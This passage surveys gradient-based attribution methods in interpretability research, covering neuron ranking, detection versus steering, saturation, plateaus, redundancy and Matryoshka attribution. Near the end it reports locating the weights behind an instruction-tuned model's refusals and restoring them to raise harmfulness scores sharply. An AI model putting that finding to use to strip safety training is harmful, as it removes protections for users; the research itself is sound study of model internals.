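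Researchers can also skip the factorization and rank individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They computed attributions for the difference between the logits of the two verbs, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

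They kept the highest-ranked units and replaced the others with their average activations. If m is the average difference in logits on new sentences, then

faithfulness = (m(kept units) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none)),

where m(none) is the result when they replace all the units. Faithfulness should be close to one. They also do the reverse, replacing only the top units, in which case the same ratio should be close to zero.

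About 100 MLP units were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Using the MLP's outputs instead of its units' activations required about 100 times as many. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity gives individual units a special role.

The comparison also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, it took more units than autoencoder latents to reach the same faithfulness. The difference disappeared with RelP, a form of relevance propagation that treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the input at hand. RelP takes one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients used in the comparison took ten.

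The nearly one-hot components in CoinRun also suggest that ranking units can sometimes replace factorization. But choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrow task, and circuits for other behaviors can be harder to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 units had high attributions. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top prediction.

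Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later automated the grouping in *ADAG*, again using attributions. They describe each unit by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the unit contributed to each of the top logits. Two units count as similar only if they match on both. They then cluster similar units across many prompts. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs of units within a group had opposite effects on all the logits, compared with 14.4% with ordinary k-means clustering on the combined scores.

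## Detecting a concept and changing the output

A component can be relevant to a model's behavior in two ways. Researchers may be able to use its strength to detect a concept, as when it is high on French text and low on English text. Or they may be able to intervene on it to change what the model does, such as which language it writes in. The best direction for detection can be a poor choice for intervention, and vice versa.

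Suppose a concept raises one unit's activation by 10 and another's by 1, and both units also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The output depends on the two units with weights of 0.1 and 5. The difference in activations, (10, 1), is the best direction for detecting the concept and separates inputs with and without it by about 10 standard deviations. But a step of length one in that direction changes the output by only 0.6. A step of length one along the gradient, (0.1, 5), changes the output by 5, but the gradient separates the inputs by only 1.2 standard deviations. Steering along (10, 1) can produce the same change in the output with a step about eight times as long, but a longer step is more likely to disturb other things the model is doing.

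Sparse autoencoder latents can also respond to a concept without having much effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Some latents responded strongly to one name when it was the right answer. The more selective these latents were, the less effect they tended to have on the output (a correlation of −0.56). When the prompts changed, for example to a different sentence frame, the latents' effects weakened substantially even where they still responded to the same names.

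Interventions can also give different results depending on what they test. Removing one of these latents lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.7 logits, compared with an average lead of 3.73. When Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, however, the model still gave the right name on 98% of prompts, so the latents contributed to the answer but were not necessary for it. Behavioral relevance is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much changing a component changes the model's behavior in the expected way on new inputs and how little it changes anything else.

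### Circular tests

A component can be scored by |g·d|, the rate at which the output changes along the component's direction d, where g is the output's gradient. Among directions of length one, the gradient's direction gets the highest score. Components found using gradients can therefore score higher than others just because the method and the test both use the gradient.

Such a test also can't reveal the method's mistakes. When gradients saturate, a factorization guided by them can miss an activation that matters, and a test based on gradients would wrongly indicate that the activation doesn't matter.

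Ablation and steering avoid this problem because they measure the model's actual output. But other parts of a test's design can still favor one method, as they do to some degree in patch flipping, the NPEFF perturbation test and the steering test for gradient SAEs.

The most convincing evidence comes from editing a component on new inputs and measuring a behavior that wasn't used to find the component, such as the collision counts in CoinRun. To show that gradients helped, researchers also have to make the same edits to components found in activations, because those often affect the output too.

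### Three signals and two estimators

Drechsel and Herbold (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, using ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks included gender, emotion, religion, the country a city is in, and retrieving a value from a short list. In each task, they specified a concept in advance and looked for a single direction that represents it.

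Each example is a context with two possible next words, the actual one and an alternative. For gender, these might be "she" and "he". For each word, they record one of three signals:

- **Activation values:** the residual stream at the word's own position, once the word is in the text.
- **Activation gradients:** the gradient of the loss for that word with respect to the residual stream just before it.
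- **Weight gradients:** the gradient of the same loss with respect to the weights of the transformer layers.

They then turn the signals into a direction in one of two ways. The contrastive mean averages the differences between the two words:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ).

Fᵢ is the signal for the actual word, and Aᵢ is the signal for the alternative. The sign oᵢ is 1 or −1, chosen so that every difference points toward the same class. When the signals are activation values, this is contrastive activation addition, an established steering method.

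The second estimator is a small network that compresses a signal s into one number and predicts the difference D from it:

z = tanh(w·s + b), D̂ = zv + c.

It resembles a sparse autoencoder with a single latent, but it learns to predict the difference between the two words instead of rebuilding its input.

The loss for a word is −log p, so the difference between the activation gradients for "she" and "he" is the gradient of the difference between their logits, with the sign reversed. The contrastive mean averages this difference over the training examples, which gives the direction that, to first order, shifts the model between the two words fastest across those examples.

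### Scoring detection and intervention

To measure detection, Drechsel and Herbold score new examples along the direction and take the lowest of four results:

Det. = min(AUCₙ, AUCₒ, Specₙ, Excl).

AUCₙ measures how well the score separates the target class from neutral text (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and AUCₒ does the same for the hardest rival class. Specₙ is the share of neutral examples that the score correctly rejects at a fixed threshold, and Excl is the same share for the hardest rival. If a concept has no rivals, only AUCₙ and Specₙ count. Taking the minimum of these measures means a direction that confuses French with German can't make up for it by rejecting neutral text well.

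All these scores use the word itself, either because it is already in the text or because it determines the loss. A high detection score therefore doesn't show that the model predicted the word from its context.

To intervene, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at every earlier position, or to the weights. The score is

Int. = ½(ΔP⁺ + ΔP⁻),

where ΔP⁺ is how much the intervention raises the target word's average probability, and ΔP⁻ is how much the opposite intervention lowers it. If steering toward "she" raises its probability from 10% to 40%, and steering away lowers it from 70% to 50%, the score is 25 percentage points.

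A large enough change could raise a word's probability while ruining the model's other predictions, so they limit how much the change can worsen predictions on ordinary text. They measure language modeling as 1/(1 + L), where L is the average loss per token, and require it to stay at or above 99% of its original value. For a model with a loss of 3, this allows the loss to rise to about 3.04. They try 31 strengths in each direction and use the one with the most effect on validation data within this limit.

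This test measures the model's output on new examples, so it isn't strictly circular. But it favors gradients, because they are computed from the probability of the same target words that the test measures. It tests whether an average gradient still works on new contexts and with a larger step. Drechsel and Herbold measure only the next word, so a direction that makes "she" more likely would score well even if the model went on to describe a man.

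### Activation values detect and gradients intervene

Averaging their published scores over eight tasks and five models, from Pythia-70M to Mistral-7B, gives these results, with intervention in percentage points:

| Signal | Contrastive mean, detection | Contrastive mean, intervention | Learned network, detection | Learned network, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values | 0.94 | 5.5 | 0.74 | 6.2 |
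| Activation gradients | 0.88 | 12.5 | 0.82 | 8.9 |
| Weight gradients | 0.87 | 14.1 | 0.79 | 11.0 |

Drechsel and Herbold report that, for all ten models and 15 tasks, the contrastive mean of activation values is best for detection and the contrastive mean of weight gradients is best for intervention. When both use a contrastive mean, activation gradients have about twice the effect of activation values, even though both methods change the same activations. Most of the advantage of gradients therefore doesn't depend on editing the weights. The learned network is worse at detection than the contrastive mean with every signal, and with gradients it usually isn't better at intervention either.

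A method can detect a concept well and still barely change the output, as happened in a task of retrieving a value from a list. The model reads a prompt such as "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =" and has to continue with "red". In Gemma-2-2B, activation values separated right answers from wrong answers and from other text almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.996. The test used values that did not appear in training, so the activations must have picked up more than particular words. But steering with them changed the probability of the right answer by only 0.3 points. Weight gradients detected right answers just as well (0.999) and changed the probability by 42.1 points.

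Activation values detected the language of a text well, but no method changed the model's output much. This may be partly because the measure uses the probability of one particular word, so it misses interventions that make the model favor other words in the same language.

The advantage of activation gradients also varies a lot between models. On the ten tasks that contrast one class with another, activation gradients averaged 15.7 points in Qwen-3.5-2B, against 4.4 for activation values. In Gemma-3-4B the two averages were almost equal, at 7.7 and 7.4, while weight gradients reached 16.7. In Mistral-7B, activation values steered gender better than activation gradients did (37.6 points against 25.4).

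Two older methods fit the same pattern on the eight tasks and five models in the table. A logistic probe trained on activation values had an average detection score of 0.95 but an intervention score of only 3.5 points. ReFT-r1, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that makes the target words more likely, scored 0.56 on detection and 12.5 points on intervention. Its detection may be poor because its training doesn't include rival classes.

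Researchers could also use one signal to detect a concept and another to change the output. Drechsel and Herbold tried a version of the learned network that reads activation values and predicts differences in weight gradients. It generally did better than the other learned networks on both measures, but it didn't consistently beat the contrastive means.

### The effect of choosing a layer

The doubled effect of activation gradients depends on how Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer. For each contrastive mean, they tested every layer alone and all the layers together, kept whichever detected the concept best on validation data, and used the same choice for intervention. They chose a single layer 93.1% of the time.

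Using the best single layer for detection instead of all layers raised the intervention score of activation gradients by an average of 7.2 points and lowered that of activation values by 2.8. When every contrastive mean used all layers, activation gradients lost most of their lead over activation values. Weight gradients remained the best signal for intervention.

It is therefore unclear how much better activation gradients are for steering. Neither signal was tested at a layer chosen for steering, and in the two models where Drechsel and Herbold examined every layer, the layers that detected a concept well did not necessarily steer well. Choosing each signal's layer by its steering effect on validation data would test this more directly.

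### The position of the word

The three signals also come from different positions in the text. Before the next word appears, the activations are identical whether that word will be "she" or "he", so the activation contrast exists only once the word is present. But an intervention has to act before the model chooses the word. Gradients don't have this problem, because the loss for either word has a gradient at the position just before it.

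Directions derived from activation values could therefore steer badly because the values come from the wrong position, not because they lack information about influence. Such a direction may represent "the last word was 'she'" rather than "the next word will be 'she'".

Drechsel and Herbold checked this using latents from published sparse autoencoders. They normally picked the latent that best distinguished the concept once the word was present. When they picked it from the activations just before the word, the average intervention score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 percentage points. The gain was large in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, but there was none in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 or Mistral-7B. The latents still performed far worse than the gradient methods. Detection was lower in all ten models.

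They conclude that position may contribute to the advantage of gradients but doesn't fully explain it. This is reasonable for autoencoder latents, but the check doesn't establish it for contrastive means. An autoencoder has a fixed dictionary, so choosing a latent at the right position doesn't help if the dictionary has no good direction for the concept. A closer check would average the activations just before "she" in some sentences and subtract the average just before "he" in others. The two sets of sentences would also differ in other ways, but the direction would come from the position where the intervention acts.

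### What this implies for factorization

This is a cleaner comparison of signals than most, because the contrastive mean stays the same while the signal changes. But it is only indirectly relevant to unsupervised factorization. Drechsel and Herbold learn one named concept at a time, from examples that differ in that concept and little else. Subtracting one signal from the other removes much of what the two words have in common. Unsupervised factorization has to separate many features at once, without this subtraction and with none of the features specified in advance.

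The published autoencoders are the only unsupervised method in the comparison, and they had the lowest average intervention score. Their dictionaries also come from activations, so their low score can't show whether adding gradients to an unsupervised method would help. It does suggest caution about using a steering test to compare an unsupervised method with one that learned from labeled examples of the concept.

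### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Another way to judge a factorization is to compare its directions with the true ones, where these are known. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents that pass this comparison also work. The test used a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each on the network's activations, one with four active latents per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

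Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with a latent's, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature. If the matching latent never activated, Bal called it causally inert, since removing a latent that is already at zero can't change the output. The better autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches were inert. Their similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have excluded them. The poor autoencoder recovered 18 features, with three inert matches.

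The abstract's much higher figure, up to 77%, is misleading. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the poor autoencoder's 22 best matches were inert. Those 22 include matches below the similarity threshold, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing the threshold.

All five inert matches in the later run have the same cause. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. Because a latent's strength can't be negative, it activated for one feature in the pair and never for the other. Checking the sign of the similarity would have revealed this without any intervention.

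These latents could still steer the features they failed to detect. When Bal forced them to negative values, the intended feature changed 143 to 310 times as much as the other features on average. This is the reverse of the usual failure in Drechsel and Herbold's experiments, where activation values detect a concept but barely steer it. Ranking latents by attribution would also miss these latents' effect, because an inactive latent always has an attribution of zero.

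The evidence from a real language model is thin. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and compared each concept's direction with the latents of a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. The concept directions were only estimates, so Bal lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their latents was inert. Across the seven, removing the matching latent typically affected words related to the concept only 1.63 times as much as words related to the other concepts (95% interval 0.05 to 5.34). One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

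## When attributions mislead the factorization

A factorization can only find what the attribution matrix contains. If a unit matters to the output but its scores are close to zero, its column is almost empty, and NMF, PCA and sparse dictionaries will all tend to leave it out. The opposite problem occurs when the scores are wrong in the same way on many inputs. The error is then a recurring pattern, and the factorization can return it as a component. Some of these errors come from the gradients. Others come from the data, the target output or the weight each input gets, and would remain even if every gradient were exact. (So would the dependence of individual scores on a layer's axes.)

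### Saturation

Saturation shrinks a unit's scores when the unit is most active. Suppose again that y = min(a, 1), and that a is 0.5 on one input and 3 on two others. Gradient times activation gives scores of 0.5, 0 and 0, but removing the unit would lower the output by 0.5, 1 and 1. The unit adds 0.25 to the matrix's total squared score instead of 2.25, so it gets a ninth of the weight it should.

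Integrated gradients solves this problem only if the path has enough points. When a = 3, the gradient is nonzero only in the first third of the path. With five evenly spaced points, the last one at the actual activation, only one falls in that third, and the score is 0.6 instead of the correct value of 1. With ten points, the score is 0.9.

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports similar flat stretches in a language model. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the paper examines one connection between two components. The gradient was close to zero at the original activation, so a score based on that gradient alone would miss the connection. On a straight path with five points, the gradient was also close to zero in the first and last fifths. The gradients in flat stretches are accurate, because the output isn't changing there, but the points placed there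 are wasted.

Their remedy is a curved path, where each step moves the activation in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the baseline. On six tasks, this improved the faithfulness of the circuits they found (small sets of components that reproduce a behavior) by up to 17.7%. However, they multiply the average gradient on the curved path by the straight-line difference between its ends, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output.

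Attention can saturate too. *AtP* (2024) reports that many of the important components that gradients miss are queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly one position attends to another. The remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

### Activation plateaus

Language models also have broad regions in which changing the activations hardly affects the output. If researchers gradually turn the activations from one text into those from another, the output may barely change for most of the way, then change suddenly, as the post *activation plateaus where and how they emerge* describes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that untrained models lack these regions, and that the boundaries get sharper with training and model size.

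A few gradients can miss a sudden change in the output or overstate it. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 10 as an activation goes from 1.1 to 1.3, and is flat everywhere else. At an activation of 3, the correct score is 10, but the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients with ten points has one point on the slope, where the gradient is 50, and gives a score of 15. If the rise is between 1.25 and 1.45 instead, the correct score is still 10, but all ten points miss the slope and integrated gradients gives 0.

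In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activations at an early layer toward a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed. Sensitivity differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70.

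They also tested whether the response to a change v depends on Σ wᵢ|fᵢ·v|ᵖ, where the fᵢ are feature directions. The Fisher matrix assumes p = 2. They measured p at about 2.3 for directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth, and about 2 for principal components and random directions. At p = 2.3, a change along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be about 5% larger than a change along either one alone to have the same effect. The Fisher matrix therefore slightly underestimates the effect of single features relative to mixtures of them. A more serious limitation is that it describes only very small changes, which may stay on the plateau.

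The remedy is to test changes large enough to leave the plateau. Choosing a later layer may also help, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. A path that starts from zero also passes through artificial activations, which the model may treat differently from natural ones. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), later layers keep natural activations in separate regions, while artificial ones generally share a single region.

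### Noisy gradients

In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical activations. Suppose y = a + 0.1·sin(100a). Removing an activation of 3 lowers the output by about 3, but the gradient, 1 + 10·cos(100a), can be anywhere from −9 to 11.

Averaging the scores over many inputs removes most of this noise, but factorization squares the scores before averaging them. In this example, the average squared gradient is about 51, but it would be 1 without the noise. The channel therefore gets about 51 times the weight it should, and PCA may give it its own component.

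One remedy is to average the gradient over nearby points before computing the score. Another is RelP, which Arora and colleagues chose for ranking MLP units partly because earlier work had found integrated gradients noisy in deep models. But RelP isn't consistently better, and it did much worse than integrated gradients in a later benchmark of larger components.

### Later layers that compensate

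A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 to a logit directly and causes a later layer to subtract 4, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 20%, the estimated total effect is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, a fifth of the true value.

*AtP* reports evidence of cancellation between direct and indirect effects among components whose effects the gradient badly underestimated. In two of the most significant cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, whereas the median ratio was 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. Blocking the gradient at one later layer at a time breaks up the cancellation.

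Such compensation may be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven major open models. When this happens, a low score correctly describes what would happen without the component, but it is misleading as a measure of what the component contributed before later layers responded.

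### How well gradients agree with interventions

Researchers usually check gradients against activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same change from a gradient. In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimated and measured effects were fairly weakly related (R² = 0.27) and that the gradient overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

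Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error on the five components with the largest true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of it comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and the curvature of the component's own nonlinearity is almost useless for predicting it.

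Their remedy adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

estimated change = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose y = 4a − a² and a = 3. The gradient is −2, so it predicts that removing the activation will raise the output by 6. The second-order term is −9, which gives the correct answer, a fall of 3. The size of the second-order term relative to the first, here 9/6 = 1.5, serves as a warning that the gradient may be unreliable.

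| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on some tasks but barely helps with factual recall. With a single step it can make the results worse, as it did for names in Pythia. It also can't detect complete saturation, because the function is flat there and has no curvature. For example, the first- and second-order terms of min(a, 1) are both zero at a = 3.

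Agreement can be worse in other kinds of models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots from images and instructions. In one model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant. For one type of change, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts with the same sign. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Averaging over more prompts doesn't cancel such errors, and a factorization could mistake them for a feature.

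The regularity also makes the errors easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues measured the true effects on a few prompts and added each component's average error to its average score on new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. One could apply the same correction to the columns of an attribution matrix, but adding a constant to a column can't correct errors that vary from input to input.

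### Redundant units

Two redundant units can both get an attribution score of zero. Suppose y = min(a + b, 1), with a = b = 1. Both gradients are zero, and removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A factorization of the gradient scores would miss both units, and ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that they don't matter.

Integrated gradients finds both units if the path scales them together. The output rises until each unit reaches half its value, so each gets a score of 0.5. If the path changes one unit and leaves the other at 1, as some versions of the method do, both scores are still zero.

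*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of redundancy it calls attention self-repair. Attention computes a score for each position, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the positions' values. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.99. Removing the first position's score moves most of its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output falls only to 0.98. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0.

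The gradient with respect to score j is

∂y/∂scoreⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the weight of position k and gₖ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Positions with the same information have the same g, so their terms vanish. In the example, only the third position is left, and the gradient is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.005. Edin and colleagues identified such cases in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input.

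The GIM method flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which at least triples the gradient in this example. It also holds the model's normalization layers fixed, because they amplify the remaining signals when one is removed. Finally, it corrects for double counting when two factors depend on the same input.

On a benchmark that tests whole circuits, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. But when Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of changing one attention head at a time, GIM did significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. The results are compatible because GIM estimates the effect of changing several redundant parts together. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they want the effect of one unit or of a group before they can say which scores are wrong.

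Training can also account for redundancy, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' stochastic parameter decomposition. If two parts of the weights can substitute for each other, shrinking both at once damages the output, so training has to treat at least one as important.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn which components matter by testing groups of them. Each component has a score, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method does the following:

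1. Choose a random number k and a pair of contrasting prompts.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting higher weights.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, mixing each component's activation with its value from the second prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original activation and a weight of 0 replaces it.
4. Adjust the scores so that the output stays closer to what it was for the first prompt.

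Because k varies, the method learns a single ranking that has to work for both small and large groups. On average, the first training step gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps measure each component's influence with others removed, so a backup component can become more important once the component it duplicates is gone.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. These are average scores on its validation set for attention heads and whole MLP layers:

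| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times difference in activation | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution without learning | 1.33 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Using 30 points instead of 10 did not improve integrated gradients, so a coarse path doesn't explain its remaining disadvantage. The version without learning did about as well as integrated gradients, which suggests that the advantage comes from updating the scores as other components drop out. On the test set, ranking components by ablating them one at a time did worse than integrated gradients, so agreement with single ablations is an imperfect standard for attributions.

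The benchmark somewhat favors Matryoshka attribution, because the method trains on nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures. The score also has no upper limit, so a group of components can score higher by exaggerating the model's preference. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how few components the model needs to keep preferring the right answer. For connections between components, integrated gradients did better on this measure, scoring 0.94 against 0.83 for Matryoshka attribution. A version of Matryoshka attribution that more often tests small groups nearly closed the gap.

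The method's scores can't directly replace those in an attribution matrix, because factorization needs a separate score for every input, and the method learns only one score per component for a whole dataset. But researchers could use its ranking of components to check whether a factorization has missed an important unit.

### Features that are rare in the data

Even perfect attributions describe only the inputs in the dataset. Suppose a coin scores 5 in 500 of 1,000 frames, while a rare hazard scores −10 in one. The coin contributes 12,500 to the sum of squared scores, and the hazard contributes 100, or 0.8% of the total. A factorization with few components will probably leave the hazard out, although it matters twice as much as the coin when it appears. If the hazard appears in none of the frames, no method can find it from this matrix.

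Olmo and colleagues used gradient weighting so that dictionaries would reflect the features of the model more than those of its training text. But the gradients also come from a sample of text, so a feature that has no influence on the model's outputs in that sample gets no extra weight.

Attributions can change with the data. In CoinRun, the coin usually had a positive attribution in ordinary levels but generally had none in levels where researchers studying goal misgeneralization had moved it.

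The team used the altered levels both to choose the components and to compute the attributions, so we can't conclude that the network never valued the coin. A direction for coins could still exist and have some influence, but with scores too small for NMF to select it. The altered levels also lacked the speed display that the network had seen in training, so the coin's position wasn't the only difference.

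A better test would find the components on ordinary levels, hold them fixed, and compute their attributions on the altered levels. It would also record activations and gradients separately, because different changes in them can produce the same attribution. Suppose the coin's attribution falls from 5 to 1. If its activation fell from 1 to 0.2 and the gradient stayed at 5, the early layers have become worse at detecting coins. If the activation stayed at 1 and the gradient fell from 5 to 1, the later layers respond less to the coin.

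Researchers can include extra examples of rare situations or fit a separate factorization to them, but either approach works only for situations they think to include.

### Features that the target ignores

A feature disappears from the matrix if it has no effect on the chosen target. Suppose another channel in the game-playing network detects gaps in the floor. It has an activation of 6 and adds 2 × 6 = 12 to the jump logit, but doesn't change the value estimate. Its attribution is therefore 12 if the target is the jump logit and 0 if it is the value estimate.

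Factorizing attributions filters out features that don't affect the chosen output, which is useful when the aim is to explain that output. A network may represent the color of the sky, but an explanation of why the network output a jump is clearer without that feature. The filtering is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what a model has inferred. Suppose a model that assesses loan applications represents each applicant's gender, but this doesn't affect the approval logit on the applications tested. A factorization of attributions to that logit would leave gender out. The auditor could take this as evidence about those approvals, but not as evidence that the model lacks the information or doesn't use it to set the interest rate.

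In an audit, the safest remedy is to factorize the activations as well. If a feature appears in the activation factors but not in the attribution factors, the model represents it but, as far as gradients can measure, doesn't use it for this target. Researchers can also avoid much of the bias toward the predicted class by stacking attribution matrices for several targets or by using the whole output distribution. But attributions to the next-token distribution can still miss a feature that affects only later parts of a response.

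The target can also be a score for a complete response. Arora and colleagues adapted Matryoshka attribution to find which differences between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version make the tuned model refuse harmful requests. A second model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning adjusted the attribution scores. Restoring the top 1% of the weights to their values before tuning raised the harmfulness score from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on math problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. With a version of integrated gradients and the same target, the harmfulness score rose only to 59.5, and the instruction-following score fell from 74.7 to 47.5, compared with 71.7 for Matryoshka attribution.

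### A few inputs with extreme gradients

Suppose 99 inputs have the attributions (1, 0) and one has (0, 20). That single input accounts for 400 of the total squared score of 499, or 80%, so the first principal component describes only that input. Scaling every row to length one reduces its share to 1%, while capping row length at 5 reduces it to 20%.

None of these choices is always right, because a large score can be either a mistake or a real effect. If the gradient is measured on a steep slope that covers only a tiny range, the score of 20 may greatly exaggerate the effect of removing the unit. But the score may also come from the one input where a safety-relevant feature determines the outcome, and normalizing would then hide the most important row in the matrix.

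Matryoshka attribution provides some evidence that discarding size hurts results. It is usually trained with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. If the constant is tiny, the first update depends only on the gradient's sign. Arora and colleagues found that with many small components, a constant of 0.01, which preserves more information about size, worked better than the usual 0.00000001.

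Researchers can test how much this matters by fitting the factorization with and without normalization and comparing the components. If a component appears only without normalization, they can ablate it on the few inputs where it is strong. If the output changes about as much as the attributions predict, the component is worth keeping, even if it is rare. Otherwise, they can limit the size of the rows for those inputs and fit the factorization again.
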